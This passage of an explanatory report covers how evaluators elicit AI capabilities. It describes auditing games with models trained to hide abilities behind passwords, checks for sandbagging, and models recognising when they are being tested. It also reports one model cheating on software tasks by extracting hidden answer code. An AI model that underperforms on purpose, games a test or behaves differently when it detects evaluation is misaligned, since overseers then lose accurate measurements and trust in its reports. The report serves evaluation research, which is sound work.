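In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team had to identify those two. The second team first tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). The results were misleading because even unrelated text, such as Bible verses, sometimes improved the normal models' performance as much as that of the models with hidden abilities. The team classified only one of the five models correctly.

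When the rules let the researchers train the models, they trained them on one correct solution per task from a stronger model. This brought out all of the hidden ability in one model during the game and in the other when the researchers tried it afterwards. But it also raised the scores of normal models, by 10 points in two cases, and the researchers still classified only two of the five models correctly.

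One of the two models that hid their ability gained about 35 points on a set of hacking tasks, although the password raised its score by only 13. The other 22 or so points must have come from something the password didn't unlock, perhaps skill at using the tools. Part of the gain may also be luck, because the team trained the model for many rounds and kept the version that scored best on the test.

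Noughts and crosses is the clearest case of training adding an ability. After training on one winning game, most models scored close to perfect. The opponent always replied with the same moves, so a model could win every time by copying the game it had seen.

Both models that hid abilities came from the same Llama model, and all of these experiments used artificial hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to reach. When they trained tiny models from scratch to hide an ability, recovering it took two to four times as much data as when they added the hiding later.

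### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model does worse on a test than it is able to. The UK AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 leading systems by December 2025. It found that models can sometimes underperform when a prompt tells them to, but had no evidence that they do so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's summary of the findings, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

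Developers now check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a review of 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. Of these, 500 came from biology and chemistry tests on a version of the model without safeguards. Testing that version avoids mistaking a refusal for an inability. An automated grader flagged 18 transcripts. In 16 of them, Claude found a way to get more points from the scoring program but didn't use it, on the grounds that this would be gaming the test. Anthropic saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

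This is reassuring about crude cases but doesn't rule out subtle ones. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, reading transcripts revealed nothing suspicious about one of the two models with hidden abilities and led to false suspicion of normal ones.

The same document includes results from the AI Security Institute on whether Opus 5 can tell a test from real use. In tests of whether it would sabotage safety research, it mentioned that it might be in a test 9.8% of the time. When the institute asked it to tell a real record of use from a synthetic imitation, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. How often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor guide to whether it could recognise one. Anthropic also translated an early version's hidden states from an accounting task into text. The translations referred to a "grader", although neither the prompt nor the model's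 written reasoning had mentioned one.

None of this shows that Opus 5 scored lower on capability tests because it recognised them. The institute's tests measured a tendency, and a model that recognises a test may try harder. To measure how recognition affects capability scores, a tester could give the model the same tasks with and without signs of a test and compare the results.

### How to keep the search honest

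A search for high scores can find flaws in the test instead of abilities in the model. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon for 50% success depended almost entirely on how it scored such cases:

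| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The highest figure counts exploits as solutions. The lowest counts cheating as failure, though no one checked whether the model would have failed without it. METR concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of others, based partly on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI had shared.

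Even without cheating, a search can overfit the test items, because the best of many prompts scores highest partly by luck. The remedy, as when choosing a template, is to report that prompt's score on items the search didn't use.

METR's 2024 guidelines build a whole procedure on this idea. Testers first improve the prompts, tools and training on a set of development tasks, sorting the failures as they go:

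- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on any task, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept.
- Trade-offs have a fix that would help on some tasks and hurt on others. An agent that checks every step, for example, may run out of tokens.

The testers then run the held-out tasks. They may still repair spurious failures there, or count those runs as successes, but they must leave real failures uncorrected. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the held-out tasks suggests overfitting. METR calls these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether the three types of failure behave as it expects. Testers also have to use judgement to tell spurious failures from real ones, and a tester who calls too many failures spurious will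 overestimate the model.

Unequal effort can distort comparisons between models. If a team spends a month on its own model and a day on a rival's, the gap in scores partly reflects the extra time. METR (2024) recommends, in a companion protocol, a set token budget for each task and a set number of runs. McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple set-up for every model and recommend comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a comparison at one small budget can make older and newer models look too similar. Equal token budgets still don't guarantee equal effort, since a set-up may happen to suit one model better.

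Outside testers often have less time and information than the developer, and they may have to trust the developer's account of how it looked for the model's best performance. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its conclusion partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the model and access to the model's unedited reasoning, which should reduce this disadvantage.

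No amount of effort proves that a better method doesn't exist. Le and colleagues cite an argument that changing a model's weights or hidden states gives something closer to an upper estimate of its ability. Failing to find an ability this way is stronger evidence that the model lacks it than a failed prompt is, but Le and colleagues' own method failed on the circuit-broken models, and reinforcement learning failed when it had a poor starting point. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers state and defend the assumption that their elicitation was good enough. They think many such assumptions can't yet be justified.

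Testers can report how hard they looked for the most a model can do. The AI Security Institute asks for limits on tokens, steps, time and cost. Under its protocol, researchers run a baseline and a pilot study and record the methods that didn't work. The institute now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest budget above which the hardest task a model solves stays the same. METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, and suggests that another team then try to raise it.

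METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model. If the testers can't recover an ability they know that model has, their failure to find an ability in a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Success is less informative, because password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons.
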